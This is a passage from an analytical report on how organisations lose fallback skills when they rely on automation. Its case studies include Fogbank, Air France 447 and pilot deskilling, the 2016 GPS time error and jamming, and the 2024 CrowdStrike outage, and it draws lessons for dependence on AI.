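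The same problem has occurred without automation in nuclear weapons production, where mistakes have worse consequences. In the 1980s the United States made Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, then stopped production and dismantled most of the facilities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. A 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agency had kept few records of how to make it and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency had considered an easier substitute but was confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before.

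The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready during the delay.

One difficulty was that the new Fogbank was too pure. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites a Los Alamos National Laboratory article, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The original process had left an impurity that the warheads turned out to need, but evidently the records had not made clear that it mattered. Staff had to change the new process to put the impurity back.

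The agency denied having forgotten how to make the material. In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new production line for something so complex would have had problems, though it admitted that the retirements had made matters worse. GAO also put much of the blame on poor management. The new plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning the process. The warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long, so lost knowledge was only part of the cause.

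### How AccComp recovered

AccComp's managers at first refused to add the missing functions to the new system, because they thought accountants should be able to do the work themselves. The accountants could still open the old program offline, so they looked up how it had handled long-standing clients. They copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and worked out its method from the results. They also studied the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The company ran workshops on example cases, sent the accountants on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time made attendance compulsory. It paid the old supplier's consultants to help with the hardest cases.

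By mid-2017, roughly two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Neither paper gives a date for a full recovery.

AccComp could take two years to recover because its accountants could correct their mistakes afterwards and nobody's life depended on the figures. Two years would be far too long for a power grid or an intensive care ward. But people might relearn a task much faster in an emergency, so the case is a poor guide to how long recovery has to take. It is better evidence that an organisation can be unable to do a task properly and not find out for months.

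AccComp also had plenty of help, because it was the only company in this case that had lost the program. If a widely used AI service failed, thousands of customers would ask its supplier for consultants at once, and competent people elsewhere would be busy with their own employers' problems. Customers would usually be unable to open the AI offline to look at old cases. If the AI had learned the task from examples, it might not contain a simple method that people could copy into a spreadsheet.

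AccComp could have avoided much of the trouble by testing its staff before it switched off the program. If the accountants had done a few clients' reports by hand and compared them with the program's, they would probably have noticed the missing entries while the key user was still there to explain them. A written exit plan, which some regulators now require, might not have been enough, because people could not have included steps they did not know about.

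AccComp later changed how its teams worked, so that accountants had to try solving problems among themselves before turning to the team leader. It also tried again to automate some of the repetitive work. The accounting manager told the researchers that thin profit margins made automation the right choice. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that he still considers the old program highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. He may be right that the program was worth having, since it produced years of accurate reports and saved a great deal of work, but neither paper compares those savings with the effort of relearning the task.

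## Airline pilots and flying by hand

AccComp never tested whether its accountants could still do the work without the program, but airlines have tested their pilots for decades. Flying is therefore the longest test of whether a profession can rely on automation and keep its fallback capacity. The best-known failure is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

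The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the seabed 23 months later. According to its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain went to rest at about 2:00 and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The other, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 6,547. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

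### Four minutes and 23 seconds

At 2:10:05 the autopilot switched off. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sources of airspeed information so that it could survive the loss of one, but the ice disrupted all three. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

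The pilot flying pulled the nose up while moving his stick from side to side to stop the aircraft from rolling. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen from 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. At 2:10:16 his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds". He read out some warning messages in no clear order, noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

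By 2:10:49 he had the rolling under control and had lowered the nose to about 6 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning began sounding continuously. He applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The airspeed displays were all working again within about a minute of the first fault, but he kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The aircraft was at roughly the same height as when he had left, but it was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning depended on sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air, which the computers ignored whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose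 again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. None of the three pilots had mentioned the stall warning.

### Hands and understanding

The first mistakes were of manual skill. The pilot flying moved the stick much too far, and at that height even a modest climb uses up speed quickly. He had largely steadied the aircraft after about 45 seconds, but the later mistakes came mainly from not understanding the situation. Neither copilot connected the missing airspeeds with the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognised the stall. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, or could not stall. His display probably misled him too, because the bars that show a pilot where to steer had reappeared and were pointing up.

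The two kinds of failure made each other worse. The BEA points out that the safety plan for lost airspeed assumed a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. This crew did not hold the flight path, so they had far less time and attention to diagnose it.

It is less clear that automation had taken away a skill these pilots once had. Both copilots had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the previous six months, but neither had practised this or flying by hand at high altitude, so they had mostly never learned what they needed. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings while cruising before 2009 and often failed to apply the procedure, yet they had not strayed far from their flight paths. Flight 447 is therefore a poor guide to how a typical crew would have coped.

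### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested more ordinary performance. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, into a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand while following a flight director (a display that shows how to steer), and then by hand from the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error whenever a pilot was more than 10 knots off an assigned speed or 300 feet off an assigned altitude.

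The pilots' manual control held up fairly well. While descending towards the airport, they missed 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot and 5 of 48 in each of the hand-flown conditions, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble during the busy climb after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions.

The pilots did worse at keeping track of their position. Casner and colleagues switched off the computer that follows the aircraft's progress and steers it along its route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but only one completed the whole exercise without a mistake. Four did not set the course for the final approach, three went below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the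 landing. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the computer has to do the "flat-out intellectual work" of building and updating a mental picture of the flight.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them.

| Fault | Remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
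| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their heading | 9 |
| All airspeeds wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

The last fault resembled the one on Flight 447. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, and nearly all worked out what was wrong. But half of them set off the warning at least four times before resolving the problem, and one set it off 13 times.

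Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't prove that their skills had declined. Casner and colleagues infer the decline from a survey in which all 16 pilots recalled thorough training in beacon navigation but none still practised it. The inference is reasonable, because a 1971 experiment that they cite found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. The conditions were also harsher than in real life, because the pilots were flying to an unfamiliar airport and the copilot had been told not to point out mistakes.

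### Why it matters that thinking skills fade first

An examiner who sees a pilot land smoothly may conclude that the pilot could manage without automation, even though the pilot might not be able to work out where the aircraft is. Practice can also mislead. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which exercises their handling of the controls but leaves the decisions to a computer. Only two at least sometimes practised with both off.

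Most of the work that institutions give to AI is mental. Checking doses or forecasting grid demand takes little manual skill, so the navigation results are a better guide than the hand-flying results to what pharmacists and grid operators might lose. Losing the ability to diagnose faults would also leave them more exposed to errors that trigger no alarm.

Pilots might be able to keep these skills by closely following what the automation does. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Inattention may have eroded their skills, or they may just have been less careful people. Either way, telling pilots to pay attention may not help much. Their minds wandered 20% of the time when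 the navigation computer was on and 5% when it was off, and the researchers doubt, as Bainbridge did, that people can stay focused on a machine that seldom fails.

### What regulators and airlines did

Airlines preserve fallback capacity mainly through recurrent training, which continues throughout a pilot's career and includes simulator sessions and checks by an examiner. The captain of Flight 447 had completed training and a check in October 2008 and again in April 2009. The training system was working as designed, but its exercises were too predictable. BEA found that pilots more or less knew which failure was coming, and that they practised stalls at low altitude, where they expected the warning. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the faults no better than the others. Regular drills may therefore preserve only the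 ability to deal with the failures included in them.

The BEA recommended that pilots be required to practise recovering from stalls by hand regularly, including at high altitude. American and European regulators have since required airlines to provide upset-recovery training, in which pilots practise regaining control of an aircraft that has stalled or tipped into an abnormal position.

They also want pilots to fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls for every pilot to be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually, and advises airlines to identify suitable occasions for practice. The guidance is not binding, so an airline that finds few suitable occasions breaks no rule. Long-haul pilots already have few. The more experienced copilot on Flight 447, for example, had flown for 204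 hours in the six months before the crash but made only nine landings.

Newer pilots may need more than practice. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly good results for hand control apply to pilots who once mastered it, and might not hold if airlines taught it less thoroughly. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) forecasts that the industry will need 633,000 new pilots between 2025 and 2044. Many will have flown only highly automated airliners, the situation Bainbridge warned about.

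### One pilot or two

Regulators are considering whether airliners need two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied a plan to leave one pilot alone during the cruise while the other rests, with single-pilot flights as a possible later step. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the agency concluded that more research and new technology would have to come first. EASA found that nobody could sufficiently show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two with today's cockpits.

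The main problems EASA listed included the risk that the lone pilot would fall ill or become drowsy, the lack of anyone to cross-check their actions, and the grogginess of a colleague woken in an emergency. The last of these recalls Flight 447, whose captain came back after a minute and a half and could not work out what had happened. Deskilling was not among the main problems. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took the study to mean that the idea had stalled for now. The association's members have jobs at stake, but its reading is close to EASA's own.

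EASA has not ruled out the idea permanently. It wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots first, and a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness might later lead it to reconsider. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for cockpit AI.

The latest American dispute concerns business jets. For about 40 years, the FAA let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone, although the aircraft were certified for two pilots. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), published in September, ended this practice. The FAA had found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar Citations designed for one. This finding supports keeping two pilots in cockpits designed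 for two, but it does not show that two pilots are always safer.

The FAA had also found incomplete training records and improper checks, some with falsified records. Thirteen of the 14 holders of one type of exemption lost it or could not extend it. Even in aviation, a training certificate does not always show that somebody can do the job. Ryan (2026) reports in *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, is nonetheless open to a new single-pilot route with extra training and changes to the aircraft.

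### Has automation been a good bargain?

Flying became much safer as automation spread, which is a serious objection to worrying about dependence. Airlines made about 35 million jet flights in 2025, more than twice as many as in 1995, while the number of accidents has fallen decade by decade. Airbus calculates that over the past ten years the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. With as many flights as in 2025, the difference between these rates amounts to about three fatal accidents a year. The rates already include crashes caused by pilots who were out of practice, so even if automation does erode pilots' skills somewhat, passengers still seem to be much safer overall.

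The figures need some caution because they come from Airbus, which sells these aircraft. Airbus left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause, but including it would add less than 0.01 to the newer jets' rate. A bigger problem is that both generations have autopilots and navigation computers, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of the safety limits, along with anything else that differs between newer and older aircraft. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* records no fatal loss of control in the newest generation in the last decade. Flight 447 belonged to that generation but crashed too long ago to count. Still, I find it hard to believe that airliners would be safer if airlines removed the automation to keep pilots in practice.

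But aviation got this result with expensive arrangements that most users of AI lack. Pilots need a licence, and they lose the right to fly if they fail their checks. The law makes airlines pay for recurrent training, so an airline can't undercut its rivals by skipping it. A second pilot is there to catch mistakes. After a crash, investigators spend years finding out what went wrong, and the BEA made 41 recommendations after this one.

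Aircraft also rarely fail together. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Flight 447, other aircraft kept flying normally, and when a fault does affect many flights at once, as in the US ground stop of November 2026, controllers can keep aircraft on the ground. Accident rates measure risk well when failures happen one at a time, but they are much less informative about a failure that could happen everywhere at once and hasn't yet, because the rates don't include it until it occurs.

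Other professions could copy some of these arrangements. A hospital could license the staff who take over from its AI, pay for their practice and test them with unexpected faults. Keeping its AI from failing on the same day as everyone else's would be much harder, because that depends on what other hospitals buy and what their suppliers rely on.

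## Satellite navigation as a hidden common dependence

Airliners seldom fail together, but most navigate with help from the same satellites as ships, delivery vans and ambulances. Phone networks, power grids, broadcasters and stock exchanges also set their clocks by these satellites. The US military runs the best-known system, the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone can use for free. Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou work similarly. A fault in GPS can therefore be a common cause of trouble in industries that otherwise have little to do with one another.

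### How GPS gives position and time

About 30 GPS satellites circle the Earth at a height of 20,200 km. Each carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its position. The signal takes at least 65 milliseconds to reach the ground, and a receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

A receiver could work out its position from its distances to three satellites if its clock were perfect. But most receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite, which lets it solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates. It can then correct the clock, so finding a position also gives it accurate time. A receiver on a phone mast never moves and is used only to get the time.

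*An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems* (Lombardi, 2021) explains how accurate time, a by-product of satellite navigation, became essential. Clocks accurate to a microsecond were difficult to build and expensive to maintain until GPS made them almost free, and engineers then designed new systems around them.

Until 1984 the American telephone network took its timing from three caesium atomic clocks underground in Missouri. When AT&T broke up that year, each successor company needed its own reference clock. Caesium clocks were usually too expensive, so the reference today is nearly always a GPS clock. Mobile networks depend on GPS even more, because many of them lose calls or data if the clocks on different masts drift apart by more than a few microseconds. Lombardi notes that nobody has designed a phone network that needs better timing than GPS easily provides,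 which suggests that engineers wrote the requirements to fit GPS. He estimates that American mobile networks contain between 350,000 and a million GPS clocks.

Grid engineers use GPS time to find faults. A fault sends a pulse along the power line in both directions, and the arrival times at the two ends show where it started. If the pylons are 300 metres apart, engineers can identify the one nearest the fault as long as the clocks at the two ends agree to within a microsecond. Stock exchanges use GPS time to time-stamp orders, so that regulators can tell whether a broker put a large customer's order ahead of earlier ones. Digital radio networks use it to synchronise neighbouring transmitters, which send the same stream and interfere with each other if they get out of step.

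All these choices were sensible, and none required anyone to consider what would happen if every industry lost GPS in the same week. A US government report raised the problem in 2001 and called for backups. The problem was still unsolved nearly twenty years later, when a presidential order described GPS as a "largely invisible utility".

Some of the industries are more exposed than others. Lombardi expects a long outage to severely disrupt mobile networks. Stock exchanges would probably keep trading, but with less protection against fraud. A task force of grid specialists concluded in 2017 that GPS disruptions make the grid slower and more expensive to run but do not stop it.

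### The error of 26 January 2016

Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard behind civil clocks, occasionally gains a leap second to stay in step with the Earth's rotation. GPS time has no leap seconds, so by January 2016 it was 17 seconds ahead of UTC, to within a few billionths of a second. The satellites broadcast the number of whole seconds and a small correction for the remainder. The correction is a fixed offset plus a daily drift multiplied by the number of days since a reference date.

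On 25 January 2016 the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite, SVN 23, launched in 1990. *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016), a talk by a professor at the British timing company Chronos Technology, gives the most likely account of what went wrong. The control software took its reference date from the oldest satellite in the fleet, and nobody had removed SVN 23 from the list, so the software fell back on the first day of GPS time, in January 1980. The drift was only about a billionth of a second per day, but over 36 years it added up to 13.7 microseconds.

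Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues reconstructed the next 14 hours in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*. The first satellite began broadcasting the wrong correction at 23:26. Operators send each satellite new data about once a day, and these routine uploads had spread the error to 15 satellites, half the fleet, by 07:46. The operators received no warning at the control station. The Air Force confirmed at 07:49 that users were having problems, according to a press release reprinted in *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues, 2016). Curry's support desk had logged its first alarm more than seven hours earlier. The operators stopped the uploads, found the cause, and by 13:11 had replaced the data on all 15 satellites.

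Positions were unaffected, because receivers calculate them from GPS time without the UTC correction. Many receivers that supplied UTC also avoided the error by checking the correction's date. Each correction is valid for six days, and the faulty one, dated 1980, appeared to be from May 2014 because the week counter restarts every 256 weeks. Receivers that rejected it could use correct data from another satellite, since at least one was always in view everywhere on Earth. But many receivers did not check the date, and Yao, Lombardi and colleagues (2017) estimate in *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* that many thousands of clocks went wrong.

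Chronos dealt with nearly 5,000 alarms over four days, according to GPS World's *Research Online*. Some of its customers had much less trouble than others, mainly because of what they had besides GPS.

| Customer in Curry's list | Other sources of time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transport communications network | None | Local switches ran unsynchronised |
| Global fixed-line network | None at about 40 points | Nearly 2,500 alarms; those points ran on their local clocks |
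| Mobile network | Time from another phone company | Equipment rejected GPS and switched over |
| Mobile network | Rubidium atomic clocks and network feeds | No harm |

Borrowing time from another phone company works only if that company's time does not come from the same faulty signal. Mujunen and colleagues report that the error severely disturbed the BBC's digital radio broadcasts. Curry points out that digital radio transmitters had backup equipment, but that all of it took its time from GPS. Similarly, the three airspeed probes on Flight 447 served as backups for one another, but ice blocked all three.

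GPS gave no warning of the error. The alarms came from better-equipped users, whose equipment compared GPS with another time source. Such a comparison can still mislead. At the Metsähovi observatory in Finland, where Mujunen and colleagues work, an alarm wrongly reported that an atomic clock was 13 microseconds off, because staff had written the check to catch failing atomic clocks and had assumed that GPS would be right. When they looked at all their equipment, they found that the atomic clocks were steady and that three of the four GPS receivers had jumped, at different times. Observatories on other continents soon confirmed the GPS error. With only one atomic clock and one receiver, the staff would have had no easy way to tell which was wrong.

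The explanation took days to reach everyone. At first, the only official public notice was about the retired satellite. An engineer at the German clock maker Meinberg worked out that the satellites were sending bad corrections and posted the details in *GPS jumps of -13.7 us*, a thread on a mailing list for clock enthusiasts. The Air Force sent its statement to a specialist mailing list on 27 January, and it appeared on the official GPS websites the following week.

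This was a mild case. Curry describes a worse one from 1 April 2014, when every GLONASS satellite broadcast corrupt data for 11 hours and receivers made huge position errors.

### Checking a clock and checking an AI

AI could become a hidden common dependence in a similar way. A hospital may buy rota software from one company and prescription software from another without knowing that both run on the same model. If it buys a third product as a check, that product may run on the same model too, so the check would not be independent. And when the AI is wrong, staff who are used to treating it as the standard may blame the person or system that correctly disagrees with it, as happened with the Metsähovi alarm.

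Errors in GPS are much easier to prove than errors in AI, because time and position are physical quantities. A caesium clock keeps time by counting the vibrations of atoms, so it will show a different time from a faulty satellite, whoever built it. No instrument can measure whether a loan application is sound or a frail patient's dose is wise, so people have to judge, and any other models they use to help may make the same mistakes. The comparison with GPS is closest where the AI's output can soon be checked against what happened, as when a grid operator learns within a day whether a demand forecast was right.

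GPS also has a published specification, so a simple date check was enough to reject the bad data. An AI model's output seldom contains such an obvious sign of error.

### When the signal disappears

GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a small transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out. In spring 2008 the lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland tested how this would affect a ship, in a trial described in *GPS Jamming and the Impact on Maritime Navigation* (Grant, Williams and colleagues, 2009). The Ministry of Defence operated a jammer near Flamborough Head, on England's east coast, while the lighthouse vessel *Pole Star* sailed between two points.

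When the ship entered the jammed area, alarms sounded all over the bridge. The GPS receivers lost their position, as did the transponder that tells other vessels where the ship is, the system that holds the ship in place, and the distress radio. The electronic chart froze. The equipment had looked like a set of separate aids, but it all depended on GPS. The crew coped, but they had known the jamming was coming. An unprepared crew would first have had to work out that all the alarms had one cause, perhaps at night in a busy channel.

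Unlike most users of the faulty time signal in 2016, the *Pole Star*'s crew knew that something was wrong. Jamming can be harder to notice when it makes a receiver show a false position, which is more dangerous than a blank screen.

A second satellite system helps with some failures. In July 2019 a fault in Galileo's ground equipment stopped its navigation service for about a week, but few people noticed because most receivers could also use GPS. A second system is less useful against jamming. Lombardi warns that interference with GPS may also block other satellite systems, since their frequencies and signal strengths are similar.

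Jamming and spoofing (the broadcast of fake satellite signals) became common around the Baltic and in the Middle East, and continued into 2026. In 2024 Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month because approaches to the airport relied on GPS. Most larger airports also have ground-based equipment, so flights there could continue. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted the reported positions of hundreds of ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz.

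### What an outage would cost

The best-known American estimate of the cost of a GPS outage is about $1 billion a day, from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International. The estimate is for an unexpected 30-day outage and, according to GPS World's *What value does precise timing hold for GPS*, assumes that the other satellite navigation systems would fail too. The cost could be higher in the planting season, when farmers use GPS to steer machinery and place seed. Trajectory Magazine's *A Vulnerable GPS* gives $45 billion as the top of the range and quotes RTI's warning that the estimate is very uncertain, partly because no such outage has happened.

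*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023), a study by the consultancy London Economics, estimates that an outage of satellite navigation systems (GNSS) would cost Britain £1.42 billion over 24 hours and £7.64 billion over seven days. The British estimate per day is higher than the American one, although the American economy is several times larger. This is partly because emergency services make up 46% of the British seven-day figure but are not among the ten industries in the American study. Both estimates are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

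The British study also shows that losing a technology can cost much more than never having had it. Satellite navigation is worth £13.6 billion a year to the United Kingdom, or about £37 million a day, compared with a world that had never adopted it. A sudden outage would cost about £1.1 billion a day, roughly 30 times as much. Tracking emergency vehicles and crews, for instance, is worth £110 million a year, but a week without it would cost £1.97 billion. If satellite navigation had never been adopted, dispatchers would have kept some other method and the staff to run it. The loss of such fallbacks largely explains the difference.

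Losses are small where a fallback still exists. Crewed aircraft have other ways to navigate, and Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that aviation would lose only £4 million over the week. Ports would lose £1.3 billion, mainly because automatic cranes, which have no substitute, would stop.

The estimated average cost per day of losing satellite navigation falls from £1.42 billion in a one-day outage to £1.09 billion in a week-long one. This is probably because most of the harm comes from activities that have no buffer against an outage. Drivers and ambulance dispatchers lose satellite positioning immediately, and then some of them adapt.

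Services that need only the time follow a different pattern, because their local clocks can keep time for a while after the satellite signal is lost. Lombardi shows a rubidium clock that stayed within a microsecond for about 73 hours after engineers disconnected its antenna. After 110 hours it was off by 5 microseconds. A caesium clock was off by only 0.3 microseconds after about eight months, but few sites have one. A phone network with rubidium clocks might therefore work normally for three days and then deteriorate quickly, while people were still adjusting to the loss of satellite navigation.

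The British estimate counts no loss for phone networks because an earlier study had judged that they could run for five days without satellite signals, and Flytkjær and Sabri assumed seven. RTI put the loss to American telecommunications from a 30-day outage at between $5.5 billion and $14.2 billion. If British networks began to fail on the fourth day, a week-long outage could cost far more than £7.64 billion, since ambulance crews and many shops rely on those networks.

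Phone companies could buy better clocks, but they would pay the full price while much of the benefit went to others. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs of this market failure, in which users have too little financial reason to guard against the wider damage.

### Sextants and ground-based radio

Some institutions have started to revive the skills that GPS replaced. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in celestial navigation in 2015, years after dropping them. An officer with a sextant, an accurate watch and a clear sky can fix a ship's position to within a few miles, and jamming does not affect the method. This is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. Many modern uses of GPS, such as giving phone masts the time to within a microsecond, have no manual skill to revive because people never did the work by hand.

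The most complete substitute is probably eLoran, a modernised version of a radio navigation system from the Second World War. It provides both position and time, and its signals are hard to jam because they come from transmitters on the ground and can be vastly stronger than GPS signals. It kept working during the *Pole Star* trial, and Curry's measurements show that the 2016 error did not affect it.

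The United States began building such a backup and then abandoned it. Engineers started modernising its old Loran-C stations in 1997, and an independent team concluded that eLoran was the only system that could back up all the functions of GPS. But hardly anyone still used Loran-C, and there was no guarantee that industry would build eLoran into its equipment. The government switched off every station in 2010. GPS had worked so well that its backup looked like a waste of money, and Bainbridge foresaw that operator training at reliable plants would be hard to justify for the same reason.

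Interest has since revived, most clearly where the threat is close. South Korea already has eLoran and plans three more stations because of continued interference from North Korea, according to *GPS Backup* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for such backups. Elsewhere, much of the work is at an earlier stage. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal and three European Space Agency projects, and its *RFI* (2026) reports that the British government was asking suppliers in November about alternatives to satellite timing and positioning. New transmitters will not be enough, because phone companies, ports and shipowners will also have to pay for receivers during years when GPS is working well.

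## Faulty updates in July 2024 and November 2026

On 19 July 2024, a faulty file from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then most of the affected computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, and people had to repair many of them one at a time. In January 2016, by contrast, receivers on the ground could return to normal once the US Air Force had sent its satellites the right data.

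CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything and is hard for an intruder to switch off. Running there is also risky, because an error in the kernel makes Windows stop the whole machine, not just close the faulty program as it would with an ordinary one.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

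CrowdStrike updated Falcon by releasing new versions of the program and by sending out small content files that Falcon used to recognise new kinds of attack. Customers could delay a new version until others had tried it, but the content files went to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen to delay new versions.

CrowdStrike's analysis, published in August 2024, traces the crash to a new version of Falcon, released that February, that could check how programs on a computer communicate. Its specification listed 21 fields that a content file could set criteria for, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for five months because every content file accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. CrowdStrike's tests also accepted any value in that field.

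The file of 19 July was the first to require a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program approved it, because that program was also written as if Falcon would have 21 values. On customers' computers, Falcon had a list of only 20, so when it tried to read the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, which buy this kind of protection because their work is important.

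### Repair by hand

The faulty file stayed on each computer's disk after CrowdStrike withdrew it. Falcon starts early so that it is running before any intruder's software. When a machine restarted, Falcon usually read the file and crashed Windows again before the machine could download the replacement. Some computers downloaded it in time after several restarts. For the rest, somebody had to start the machine in a stripped-down mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type in a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had also crashed.

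Too few people had the time, the keys and physical access to make these repairs, though the work required no rare expertise. A technician who needs 15 minutes for each machine can repair 32 in an eight-hour shift, so a company with 10,000 crashed machines and 30 technicians would need more than ten shifts. If it had cut its technicians to ten because AI now handled most support requests, it would need about a month of daily shifts. CrowdStrike reported that the number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its previous level by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

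Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Most of the big American carriers were close to normal within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and put the cost at $500 million. Even after the servers were running again, the crew-tracking software had a huge backlog of changes, so Delta had aircraft and pilots but didn't know which pilots could fly which aircraft. CrowdStrike disputes that its file explains the whole delay and says Delta turned down offers of help.

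The best measurements for hospitals come from Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues, who published them in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They had been scanning hospital networks from the internet and could see which services stopped responding. Of 2,232 American hospitals, 759 (34%) had a disruption. They counted 1,098 affected services, including 239 that dealt directly with patients, such as access to records and scans. Most services came back within six hours.

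CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", partly because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks used Falcon, and a separate Microsoft cloud failure had begun the evening before. That is a fair objection to treating 759 as an exact count, but coincidence is unlikely to explain most of the 759. The study did not measure harm to patients. Hospitals postponed non-urgent operations and worked on paper, but nobody has established how many people were worse off as a result.

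Insurers were expected to cover only a small part of the cost. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, of which it expected insurance to pay between $540 million and $1.08 billion. Both figures came from a model produced within days of the crash rather than from actual claims.

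Most AI services run in the supplier's data centres, so engineers can usually restore service for everyone with one repair. That should make an AI outage easier to end than the CrowdStrike failure. But companies also install AI agents on their own computers and give them permission to change settings and files. If an agent left ten thousand machines unable to start, the machines would have to wait for technicians, as they did after the CrowdStrike failure.

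### Microsoft's dormant defect

In November 2026 several large American systems failed within a week. The first was Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting software Teams. The failure lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of Microsoft's final report.

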